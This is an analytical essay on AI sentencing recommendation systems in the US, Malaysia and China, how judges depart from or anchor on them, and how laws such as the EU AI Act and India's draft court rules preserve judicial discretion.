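The best-known legal challenge to risk scores in sentencing is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

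Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process in three ways. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. The score took his sex into account. And the score was based on how groups of people behave, whereas he had a right to a sentence based on his own character and conduct.

The third argument had some support from the company's own guide, which said risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might violate Loomis's right to an individualised one. But it thought a score considered alongside other evidence could help a judge individualise a sentence by adding information. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with about one score in ten because of circumstances the tool missed, and the court expected judges to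 use similar discretion.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court called risk assessment a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, since a sentence has purposes besides preventing reoffending.

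The court also required any report containing a COMPAS score to give the judge five warnings. The company that makes COMPAS has kept secret how it weighs the factors. The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular individuals. Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often. The tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population. COMPAS was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

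These limits are hard to apply. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but judges who do so are surely also using scores to help decide who goes to prison. Whether a score determined a sentence is also hard to establish. Loomis's judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it, and the court accepted this. Any judge could say the same, and a defendant would have little chance of proving otherwise.

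In separate opinions, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it, and Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. Abrahamson added that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from the company that made it.

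In *State v. Headley* (2019), Iowa's Supreme Court also allowed judges to consider risk assessments. By 2023, according to Stevenson and Doleac, 27 states used some form of risk assessment in sentencing, and in six more at least one county used or permitted it.

In *Loomis*, the court quoted the corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. None of the five warnings the court required mentions age, so a judge could read them all without learning how much of an 18-year-old's score came from age.

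## What have courts done with sentences recommended from past cases?

A COMPAS score doesn't recommend a sentence, so Loomis's judge still had to decide how many years to impose. Courts in Malaysia and China have gone further by showing judges a sentence, or a range of sentences, calculated from other judges' decisions in similar cases. Their experience gives some idea of what happens when a judge disagrees with a sentencing model.

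### Malaysia's sentencing system

The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, developed their AI Sentencing System with Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company. A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020. It initially covered only drug possession and rape. The judge or court staff enter details of the case, and the program recommends a sentence based on comparable cases in the two states. Malaysia has described it to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges", according to *Malaysia* (2026), an account of AI in the country's criminal justice system from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government.

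The Blavatnik account lists the inputs as age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. In an interview with Liew in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help of AI*, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, Abang Iskandar, gave a slightly different list that included gender and past acquittals. It would be odd for an acquittal to affect a sentence, so perhaps the judge meant past convictions.

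Neither list includes motive or repayment. If B were married and A single, the program might recommend a shorter sentence for B, but for the wrong reason. Abang Iskandar accepted that the inputs may leave out what is unique to a case, and said judges could then choose a different sentence.

The company removed race from the inputs, according to Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*. Nationality and occupation remained, and either could still partly indicate a defendant's race. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, wrote in 2020 that such measures were valuable but did not make the system perfect. It also noted that the training data covered only 2014 to 2019, which it considered somewhat limited compared with the large databases used elsewhere.

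Outsiders have had to guess how the program turns these inputs into a sentence. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, tried to reconstruct the method from what the first judgment disclosed, and discussed two standard techniques. Linear regression computes a weighted sum, which Justice McHugh said sentencing could not be. Logistic regression estimates a probability, such as the chance that a judge would choose prison over a fine. Khong and Ho also considered what the judgment meant by a "recommended percentage". It could be the share of past offenders who got that sentence or a measure of confidence in the prediction, and a magistrate might weigh the two very differently.

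The Khazanah Research Institute examined cases from Sabah and Sarawak and found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of them. According to Reuters, some judges went lower because of mitigating circumstances, and others went higher because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people enough.

Only the first of these reasons would help B, because it rests on facts about the defendant that the program may not have had. If the usual sentence for drug possession is too short to deter people, it is too short for almost everyone convicted of the offence, and a magistrate in the next courtroom may well disagree. Departing from the advice for the sake of deterrence therefore brings back the variation between judges that the courts introduced the program to reduce. A count of how often judges followed the advice combines both kinds of departure.

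### Three drug cases

On 19 February 2020, the magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun sentenced Denis Modili, aged 43, and Christopher Mainol, aged 26, who had pleaded guilty to possessing methamphetamine. A third man, Sukerdi bin Damit, later appealed against a sentence that the program had also recommended. The table combines the Blavatnik School's account with New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020).

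| Defendant | Methamphetamine | Recommended | Imposed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Modili | 0.01 g | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced without explanation |
| Christopher Mainol | 0.16 g | 9 months | 9 months | None reported |
| Sukerdi bin Damit | 0.07 g | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld in 2025 |

Mainol had sixteen times as much of the drug as Modili, but the program recommended a sentence one month shorter for him. The inputs could explain this. The men differed in age and perhaps in employment, and Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reports that Modili was already serving eight months for taking drugs. If someone entered that conviction as part of his record, it might account for the extra month, but neither newspaper says whether anyone did. The program may also have given the weight of the drug little importance at such tiny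 quantities, which would be sensible.

The program's inputs cannot explain why the magistrate added two months to Modili's recommended sentence. She said she wanted to send a clear message to offenders and would-be offenders. But earlier the same day she had given Mainol the sentence the program recommended, and a message about possessing methamphetamine would apply to him at least as much. She may have been responding to something else about Modili, such as his other conviction, but she didn't give that as her reason.

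Modili's 12 months and Mainol's nine are also hard to compare, because Modili had been serving his eight-month sentence since 16 December and the magistrate ordered the new sentence to run at the same time. If the new sentence started on the day of the hearing, and ignoring early release, it moved the end of his prison time from August 2020 to February 2021. It added about six months, while Mainol's sentence presumably added nine. The recommended 10 months would have added about four. Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, had asked for less than five months, also to run at the same time, which would have added nothing. A database that recorded only the length of each sentence would show Modili as more severely punished than Mainol.

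Ismail objected to the program, citing two articles of Malaysia's constitution, on personal liberty and on equality before the law. He argued that a court should consider only the material presented to it, and feared that a recommendation would influence the magistrate even though she was free to ignore it. The magistrate replied that it would help her decide. The High Court later reduced Modili's sentence but gave no reasons. It may have thought that the magistrate should not have exceeded the recommendation, or that 10 months was already too much for 0.01 grams. Anyone adding the new sentence to a database could not tell why it had been reduced.

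Sukerdi argued on appeal that the 10-month sentence the program recommended was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered "all relevant considerations". This reasoning covers the magistrate's conduct but leaves open why the program recommended 10 months and whether the magistrate would have chosen the same sentence without seeing the recommendation.

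Malaysia began extending the system to the rest of the country in 2021, and courts in Kuala Lumpur used it for 20 types of crime. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines. In one of the early Kuala Lumpur cases, a court convicted Adrian Kheung of voluntarily causing hurt. The program proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the court imposed 1,800. The recommendations came from sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, so the fine may have been higher partly because courts in the capital sentence differently from those in Borneo. To that extent, the higher fine would not show that the court saw anything unusual in Kheung's case.

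Courts in Peninsular Malaysia were still gradually introducing the tools in June 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which describes a project to interview judges and magistrates about them. Judges still had no mandatory AI training in July 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

### Why consistency appealed to Chinese courts

China's courts began experimenting much earlier. In 2006 a district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software it had developed with a technology company, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*. Several other local courts then built their own systems.

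Inconsistent sentencing was a real problem for these courts. Chinese law allows three to ten years in prison for rape without aggravating circumstances, so two judges could differ by seven years without either breaking the law. In many judgments, the court gave little explanation for the term it chose. David Wong, who was Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak when Modili was sentenced, defended Malaysia's program on similar grounds, saying that people everywhere complain when one offender gets a year in prison and another only a fine.

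Chinese officials also hoped that software would reduce corruption. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China’s smart courts*, analysed court policies and official reports and found that these documents present human judgment as a source of error and improper influence. One report praises a system for keeping "human feelings" out of judging. This argument has some merit, because a lenient sentence that someone paid for can look just like a merciful one from outside, and a published range at least makes both stand out. But a judge's sympathy for B's child is also a human feeling, and in a mitigation hearing it may be a response to a relevant fact.

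Some programs leave most of the judgment to the user. In one Chinese pilot project, a judge in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the alcohol level and the damage caused. The software then displays the average sentence in similar past cases, which can be a poor guide when a case involves a rare circumstance.

Little Judge Bao, a commercial system that some Chinese courts use, follows the official sentencing guidelines more closely. In one example, it starts from a range of 66 to 69 months and adds a month because of the large sum involved. It then takes off 60% for mitigating circumstances such as confession and compensation, which leaves 27 to 28 months. A judge can see and change the percentage, so the recommendation is easier to check than a single figure. B's repayments would fit under compensation, but the judge would probably have to account for a reason for stealing in their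 own adjustment.

### Searching for similar cases

In July 2020, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, introduced rules on searching for similar cases. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), judges must search when the relevant legal principles are unclear or unsettled, when someone proposes to refer the case to a committee of judges, or when a court president or division head tells them to. Cases count as similar if they share basic facts, points in dispute or legal issues.

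Judges search in a fixed order. They start with Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and publishes, and then look at its other model cases and judgments. Next they search the decisions of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next court up and their own court. A court should refer to a relevant Guiding Case unless newer law conflicts with it. Judges may consider the other decisions but don't have to follow them.

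A judge who finds a similar case at one level need not search the levels below it. Suppose the provincial high court once upheld a prison sentence for someone like A, while B's local court recently spared prison for a parent who stole to pay for a child's treatment. A judge who thinks the high court case is similar enough may stop there and never see the local case, which is a better match for B. Except for Guiding Cases, the rules also give preference to cases from the previous three years, so a judge will find fewer examples of rare kinds of case.

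B's lawyer could submit the parent's case. If it were a Guiding Case, the court would have to say in its judgment whether it had referred to that case and why. For any other case, the court may respond in other ways, including orally. The judge's search report goes into an internal file that lawyers cannot read, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020). The lawyer might therefore have only the court's response to the parent's case from which to infer what the judge had found.

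### Warnings when a sentence looks unusual

Other systems check a sentence after the judge has chosen it. The Blavatnik School of Government describes a platform in Jiangsu province that compares the sentence with a prediction and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Papagianneas and Junius describe a national system, Faxin, that warns judges when a decision is too far from the average in similar cases.

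Suppose the program issues a warning when a sentence differs from the predicted sentence by more than 30% of the prediction. The model trained on the 100 thefts predicted 5.5 months for both A and B, so any sentence from about 3.9 to 7.1 months would pass. A 1-month sentence is 82% below the prediction, so it would trigger a warning whether B received it or a careless judge gave it to A. If a judge overlooked the child and gave B 5.5 months, the program would issue no warning, although that sentence would be four and a half months too long.

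A warning need not do harm if the judge only has to give a reason, as Frankel wanted, but it matters who receives that reason. Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar who did fieldwork on Chinese courts, reports that judges must justify departures to court leaders before they can proceed. Luo argues in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. One provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to "algorithm-watching-person".

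B's judge would then have to persuade a superior who had not heard B speak. Papagianneas and Junius add that departing from the consensus may seriously affect a judge's career. The judge would avoid that risk by sentencing B to 5.5 months. A private explanation to a court president also doesn't help a later defendant, or a developer who wants to learn why the sentence was short, unless the judge repeats it in the published judgment.

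The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) officially give judges more freedom than this. AI may never replace the judge, its results are for reference only, and whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it. Users may also decline AI assistance. But the *Opinions* also encourage courts to develop warnings about deviations as part of court management, and allow supervisors to use AI results for reference. A judge might therefore decline to look at a recommendation and still have to answer for differing from it. The *Opinions* do not say who, if anyone, must approve a departure, so practice may vary between courts.

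Zhao Chunhua ran a stall in Tianjin where people shot at balloons to win prizes, and her guns were powerful enough to count as firearms under Chinese law. A court sentenced her to three and a half years in prison for illegal possession, but an appeal court suspended the sentence after a public outcry. Her case resembles that of Aristotle's man with the ring, whose act also fell under a law written for something worse.

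Software did not cause Zhao's first sentence. But a program that compared her only with other people who possessed several illegal guns would also have recommended prison, and a judge who wanted to spare her prison would have triggered a warning.

### What the Shanghai figures measure

Shanghai's 206 system, one of the most ambitious Chinese programs, was developed by the city's high court and the technology company iFlyTek. It helps police, prosecutors and judges by checking evidence, finding similar cases and recommending sentences. Wu and Lin write in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that it considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Its training data include the benchmark punishment in each case as well as the final sentence, so the model has more information about how the judge reached that sentence than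 most labelled examples provide.

Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin obtained data from Shanghai's prosecutors showing that cases handled with the AI system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support and 65.6% of those recommended without it. Wu and Lin think the system reduces arbitrary detention and makes sentencing more consistent.

The time saved is a real benefit if the cases were comparable, since a defendant may be in custody awaiting a decision. The acceptance rates are harder to interpret, partly because prosecutors may use the system more often in routine cases. Suppose the program has no effect on acceptance, and judges accept 80% of recommendations in routine cases and 50% in difficult ones. If 86% of the AI-supported cases and 52% of the others were routine, judges would accept 75.8% of recommendations in the first group and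 65.6% in the second, which match the published figures.

Even if the program caused the increase, better sentences are only one possible explanation. A model trained on judges' past sentences should be good at recommending sentences that judges will accept, whether or not they should. The 206 system also gives its recommendations to both prosecutors and judges, so a judge may agree with a prosecutor because both have seen the same recommendation. If the prosecutor recommended 6 months for both A and B and the judge accepted both, the acceptance rate would be 100%, even though B's sentence was wrong.

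Plea negotiations increase the effect of the recommendation. Wu and Lin report that 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which defendants can receive leniency for admitting guilt and accepting punishment. Prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted range and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Malaysian defendants also learned the program's recommendation before the magistrate passed sentence, and could then change their plea. David Wong considered this an improvement because they could make an informed decision, but that depends on the prediction being good. A prediction of three to five years that left out an important mitigating fact could persuade a defendant to accept a sentence that a full hearing would have reduced.

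In Malaysia, Ismail at least knew what the program had recommended and could object to it in open court. Defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that anyone has used it, according to Wu and Lin. If the inputs left out B's motive, B's lawyer would have no chance to point out the omission.

### The pull of a number already seen

Ismail feared that a recommendation would affect the magistrate's thinking through anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen influences their later judgment. Wu and Lin found signs of this among Shanghai's prosecutors, who found it very difficult to depart from the system's recommendation once they had seen it, even when the facts of the case might justify doing so. This evidence comes from fieldwork and does not show by how many months anchoring changes a sentence. But it is consistent with the experiment with 299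 judges from seven countries, in which an anchor influenced sentences more than precedent did.

People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In *Access to technology, access to justice*, Wu and Lin (2025) call this accountability avoidance and treat it as a separate concern from anchoring. If a sentence turns out badly, a prosecutor who followed the program can blame the program or its developer. Ismail made a similar point about inexperienced magistrates in Malaysia, for whom he said the AI "acts like a senior judge".

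Malaysian judges departed from the recommendation in two thirds of the cases that the Khazanah Research Institute examined, but the recommendations may still have anchored their sentences. If a judge would have given a defendant 4 months, sees a recommendation of 10 and settles on 7, the sentence counts as a departure even though the recommendation added 3 months. To measure this effect reliably, similar judges would have to sentence the same cases with and without a recommendation.

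Anchoring can also improve sentences. In the example of the 100 thefts, people like A deserved 6 months, people like B deserved 1, the model recommended 5.5 for everyone, and the judges' noise had a standard deviation of 3 months. If every judge moves halfway towards the recommendation, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 months. The average squared error for people like A, who are most of the defendants, drops from 9 to about 2.3.

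For people like B, the average sentence rises from 1 month to 3.25, but the average squared error falls from 9 to about 7.3. The judges in this example vary so much that even a recommendation that is too high reduces the error by making their sentences more consistent. If the judges' noise had a standard deviation of only 2 months, the squared error for people like B would rise from 4 to about 6.1. Recommendations therefore help most where judges vary widely, as they apparently did in China, and are more likely to leave people like B worse off where judges are already consistent.

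In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced plans for a different kind of system, a language model that would draft judgments in drunk-driving cases and some fraud cases. It suspended the planned trial after critics objected that judges might rely too heavily on the drafts and that there had been too little public discussion. A draft judgment might well influence a judge more than a recommended sentence alone, because it also supplies the reasons and saves the judge from writing them.

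### When recommendations become training data

The sentences that judges pass after seeing a recommendation become past cases themselves. If a developer retrains the model on them, the model learns partly from the effects of its own earlier recommendations.

Suppose the usual sentence is 6 months, but judges working without the model would give 2 months to parents who steal to pay for a child's treatment. That is a merited departure of 4 months. The model has no input for motive, and such cases are so rare that it still recommends about 6 months for everyone. Suppose also that judges move halfway towards the recommendation. These parents now get 4 months, and the departure shrinks to 2. The developer then retrains the model on the new sentences. New judges look at recent cases, conclude that 4 months is normal for such a parent, and again move halfway towards 6. The sentence becomes 5 months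 and the departure 1. After *n* rounds the departure is 4 / 2ⁿ months.

This result depends on judges taking recent sentences as their starting point. If they keep forming their own view that the parent deserves 2 months, the departure stops shrinking at 2. The result also depends on whether the model has an input for motive. Suppose it does, but it starts with no past examples of such parents, so it first recommends the usual 6 months. If each retraining sets the recommendation for these parents at their latest average sentence, there are four possibilities.

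| Model has an input for motive | Judges start from | Departure in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Recent sentences | 2 months | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| No | Their own view | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Yes | Recent sentences | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Yes | Their own view | 2 months | 3 months | 3.5 months |

The departure recovers only in the last case, because the judges keep moving the sentence back towards 2 months and the model can learn from them. In practice it would recover more slowly, because such cases are rare.

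In the first case, the court's statistics would improve as the parents' sentences got worse. Judges would agree with the program more often, fewer warnings would appear, and sentences for the same offence would be closer together. Someone who checked the model against recent judgments would also find it more accurate.

Wu and Lin warn that a system trained on past cases "replicates and amplifies" the patterns in them, but they do not measure this effect. When Malaysia's program started, it could not have amplified patterns by learning from sentences it had influenced, because its training data ended in 2019, before any judge had seen a recommendation. Leaving the data unchanged would prevent this feedback but base new recommendations on increasingly old sentences. Reuters could not reach the company to ask whether it had since expanded the database. If the company has added cases from 2020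 onwards, they may include Mainol's nine-month sentence, and the sentence length alone would not show whether the magistrate had reached it independently or followed the program's recommendation.

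## What laws and designs leave a judge room to depart?

If the magistrate who sentenced Mainol had written down a sentence before seeing the program's recommendation of nine months, we could tell whether the recommendation had influenced her. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor India's draft rules for its courts would require judges to do this. Under both, a person must make the decision, but this protects a defendant like B less than it seems to.

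### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts special duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law, according to the list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a program that analyses the facts and the parties' submissions and then drafts a judgment. A program that recommends sentences is almost certainly high-risk too.

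AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says there are exceptions for systems that don't significantly affect the outcome of a decision. According to Complaix, a compliance software vendor, a system must also meet one of four conditions to qualify. One condition covers programs that detect patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment. A company selling warnings about unusual sentences, like the warnings used in China, might try to rely on this condition. That argument should fail if the judge sees the warning before the sentence is final, because the warning is meant to influence the judge.

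Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, overseers should be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A court therefore could not lawfully buy a program that prevents judges from departing from its recommended sentence. But a judge who can override a recommendation may never do so, and knowing about automation bias doesn't eliminate it. Because Article 14 addresses how developers design software, it also does little to protect a judge whose superior dislikes overrides.

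These duties were due to apply to court systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. A system already in use on that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that installs a sentencing model in 2027 might use it for almost three years before the duties apply, although other law, including the right to a fair trial, still binds the court.

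Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the July changes more cosmetic than real. That may be true for developers who wanted lighter duties, but the changes are real for defendants, who must wait sixteen more months for the duties to apply.

The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* might help B more. If a court bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone, that person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. B's lawyer could use this right to find out that the program had no input for motive, and then appeal. But the right applies only if the court based its decision on the output, and a judge could say, as the judge in *Loomis* did, that the sentence would have been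 the same without it.

It is unclear whether this right already applies. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the postponement, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The July regulation delays only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and the right is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the delayed parts include the provisions that define them.

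### India's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* contain more about sentencing, but they are not yet law. The court took comments on them until 15 July 2026, and in November an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft.

Under the draft, AI output on a sentencing question is only advisory, and the judge must evaluate it independently. The draft bars courts from using risk scores for any purpose, including bail and predictions of reoffending, so an Indian judge could not receive a COMPAS score. It also forbids "dispute-outcome prediction". A sentencing model predicts what a judge would do, so this might ban such models, although it would then be odd for the draft to regulate how judges treat AI output on sentencing. A program that applied written guidelines might still be allowed, since it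 would not obviously be predicting anything.

Under the draft, judges could not blame the program for a bad decision, which removes, at least on paper, one reason to defer to it. They would also have to take reasonable care to verify AI output, or record in writing why they had not. This makes sense for a citation, which a judge can look up, but a judge has no similar way to check whether 5.5 months is right for B. The draft does not require judges to give reasons for following or rejecting a recommendation.

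One of its bans prevents courts from using AI for surveillance or continuous monitoring of judges unless a law specifically authorises it. This could protect departures directly, because it would probably rule out a program that compares every sentence a judge gives with a predicted one and reports the differences to the judge's superiors.

The draft is weaker on outside checks. Courts must audit their AI systems in-house at least once a year, and they are not allowed to share code or data with outsiders for that purpose. Researchers who wanted to know whether the training data recorded motives would have to rely on the court's own audit.

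### What a signature proves

International bodies have also concentrated on keeping a person in charge. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) said at the launch of its report on Asia and the Pacific, *The Algorithm in the Courtroom* (2026), that the report calls for a ban on fully automated decisions affecting liberty. At least ten jurisdictions in the region have issued, ordered or begun consulting on guidance about AI in courts, and the guidance consistently keeps decisions about people's rights under human control. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published non-binding guidelines for courts in 2025 that also call for human oversight.

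A judge who accepts every recommended sentence within a minute still satisfies a ban on fully automated decisions, because he signs each one. The program can also satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, because he could have overridden it. The warnings that *Loomis* requires wouldn't stop him, since he only has to receive them. India's draft requires more of him, but a defendant would struggle to prove that his evaluation was not independent.

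Suppose a judge gives B 1 month when the program recommends 5.5. All of these rules allow that. But if a superior starts counting her departures, a rule that a human must decide doesn't protect her, because it only requires that she make the decision. India's ban on monitoring judges might protect her. If a less attentive judge gives B 5.5 months, the European right to an explanation is the provision most likely to help B's lawyer find out what the program left out.

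Judges also need to know what a program leaves out before they can correct for it. UNDP cites a UNESCO survey across 96 countries in which 44% of people working in justice systems used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received training or guidance from their institution. The EU used to require organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but since July 2026 it has only required them to take measures that support such understanding.

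### A sentence written down first

A court can give departures more protection by having the judge record a provisional sentence before seeing the program's recommendation. The judge first hears the mitigation, and nobody can alter the provisional sentence once it is recorded. The program then shows its recommendation to the judge and the parties together, and the parties may comment on it before the judge passes the final sentence. If the judge wrote down 2 months for B, saw a recommendation of 5.5 and imposed 3, the record would show that the sentence rose by a month, and an appeal court could ask why.

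Provisional sentences would also make better training data. In the earlier retraining example, a model with an input for motive took several rounds to approach the right sentence for parents like B, because its recommendations had already raised the final sentences. If the developer retrained it on provisional sentences, it would reach the right sentence in one round.

Experiments show that seeing a number can influence judges, but not how well writing down a provisional sentence first would protect them from anchoring. A judge who has seen a hundred recommendations for employee theft can guess the next one before writing anything down. A busy judge may enter any figure just to see the recommendation, and a stubborn one may stick to the provisional sentence even when the recommendation is good. A court could test for some of these problems by withholding the recommendation in a random tenth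 of cases and comparing the final sentences with those in the other cases.

In the EU, this design might give developers a weak argument for avoiding the high-risk class. Another of the four conditions that Complaix lists covers programs that improve the result of an activity a person has already completed, and a provisional sentence seems to be such a result. But a program that moves B's sentence from 2 months to 3 has plainly affected the outcome.

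### A range and contrasting cases

A program could show a range instead of one number, with past cases from both ends of it. For B, it might show a gambler who got 6 months and a parent who got 1. The judge would then have to decide which one B resembles more, as a lawyer does when distinguishing a precedent. To find such pairs, the program would have to look for cases that ended differently, as HYPO did, not just the closest matches. It would also need the reasons for the sentences, because without them the parent's 1 month might look like a mistake.

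Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives such a range a known success rate. The developer keeps 99 past cases out of the training data, has the model predict the sentence in each, and measures how far each prediction is from the actual sentence. The 90th smallest of these errors becomes the margin on either side of every new prediction.

If the new case comes from the same mix as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. The range contains the judge's sentence whenever the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance of happening. This works with any model, though a bad one will have wide ranges.

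The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for cases like B's. Suppose that five thefts in every 100 are like B's, that judges give about 6 months for the others and 1 month for these, and that the model has no input for motive. It predicts 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.75 months for every theft. If the 90th smallest error is 2 months, the range runs from 3.75 to 7.75 months, which excludes the 1 month that judges give in cases like B's.

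| Type of theft | Cases in every 100 | Sentence inside the range | Sentence outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like A's | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Like B's | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The range misses every case like B's and still meets its guarantee. This can happen whenever such cases make up less than 10% of the total.

If the court records motive, the developer can calculate a separate range for cases like B's. This takes at least nine held-back cases, because with fewer, no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage. With nine, the margin is the largest of their errors, and the error in a new case has a nine in ten chance of being no larger. If all nine parents got 1 month, the margin is 4.75 months and the range runs from 1 month to 10.5 months. This range contains the right sentence, but a prosecutor could ask for 10 months and stay within it. Giving the model an input for motive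 would narrow the range.

Even a reliable range describes how judges sentence, which may not be how they should. About one sentence in ten will fall outside it by design, so a court would be wrong to treat every such sentence as suspect. The guarantee also no longer holds if judges change their views after sentencing the 99 cases.

### When the program gives no recommendation

A program can also abstain, giving no recommendation when a case looks too unusual. A court might, for example, have it abstain when its range is wider than 6 months or based on fewer than nine similar cases. If the file recorded B's motive, B's range would be 9.5 months wide, so the program would abstain and the judge would sentence B without an anchor.

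If the file didn't record the difference between A and B, their inputs would be identical, and the program would abstain for both or for neither. It can detect only the oddities that someone recorded. A first offender aged 93 would probably trigger abstention, because the form has a box for age. A partial remedy is to ask the judge, before any number appears, whether the case has an important circumstance that the form doesn't cover, and to withhold the recommendation if the judge says yes. This relies on the judge, rather than the program, to notice the circumstance.

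Abstention is not always better for B either. With the figures from the earlier anchoring example, people like B do better without the recommendation only if the standard deviation of the judges' noise is below about 2.6 months.

### Reasons, records and appeals

Many proposals would have judges explain their departures, as Frankel wanted. But if a judge needs half an hour to justify giving B 1 month and no time to accept 5.5 months, workload alone will push judges towards 5.5. A fairer rule would require judges to write two sentences, whether or not they depart, saying which facts mattered most and whether the program had them.

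DLA Piper recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides and use patterns of disagreement to update their systems. In sentencing, this could help developers find circumstances that are missing from the form. If a year's records contain 60 departures in employee theft cases, and 15 of them mention a relative's medical costs, the developer has good reason to add a field for them. Someone would still have to read the reasons, but could use the record to find the relevant cases.

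The effect of these records depends on who sees them. If the court publishes its reasons, a defendant in the next town can cite B's case. If the court president receives a monthly table of each judge's departures, the table will have much the same effect as the Chinese warnings, but more slowly. The court could remove the judges' names before anyone analyses the records, but in a courthouse with two judges, anyone could still tell who had made each decision.

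The law should allow appeals both when a judge departs from the program's recommendation and when a judge follows it. A prosecutor may want to argue that a departure was too lenient, but B also needs to be able to argue that the judge followed a recommendation that didn't account for the child. When the High Court in Sandakan upheld Sukerdi's 10-month sentence, it relied on what the magistrate had considered. An appeal court that also had the program's inputs, the provisional sentence and the judge's reasons could check which facts the program had used.

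### The cost of freer departures

A rule that makes it easier for judges to spare a defendant who deserves leniency also makes it easier for them to be harsh or lenient without good reason. After *Booker*, the sentencing gap between judges in the same American courthouse roughly doubled. In Virginia, the judges who reduced the effect of risk scores on young defendants also gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score and recommendation.

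How much freedom is worth having depends partly on two things that a court could measure: how much judges disagree about the same file, and how much the right sentence varies between files that look identical to the program. In the example of 100 thefts, ten of them like B's, the model's recommendation of 5.5 months has an average squared error of 2.25. Suppose every judge moves a fraction *w* of the way from their own figure to the recommendation, and the judges' noise has a standard deviation of *σ* months. The average squared error of the final sentences is then

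2.25*w*² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*²,

which is smallest when *w* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + 2.25). If *σ* is 3 months, judges should move 80% of the way. If it is 1.5 they should move half of the way, and if it is 1 they should move about 31%. So the more consistent judges already are, the less weight they should give to the program. They should also give it less weight if cases like B's are common or deserve very different sentences.

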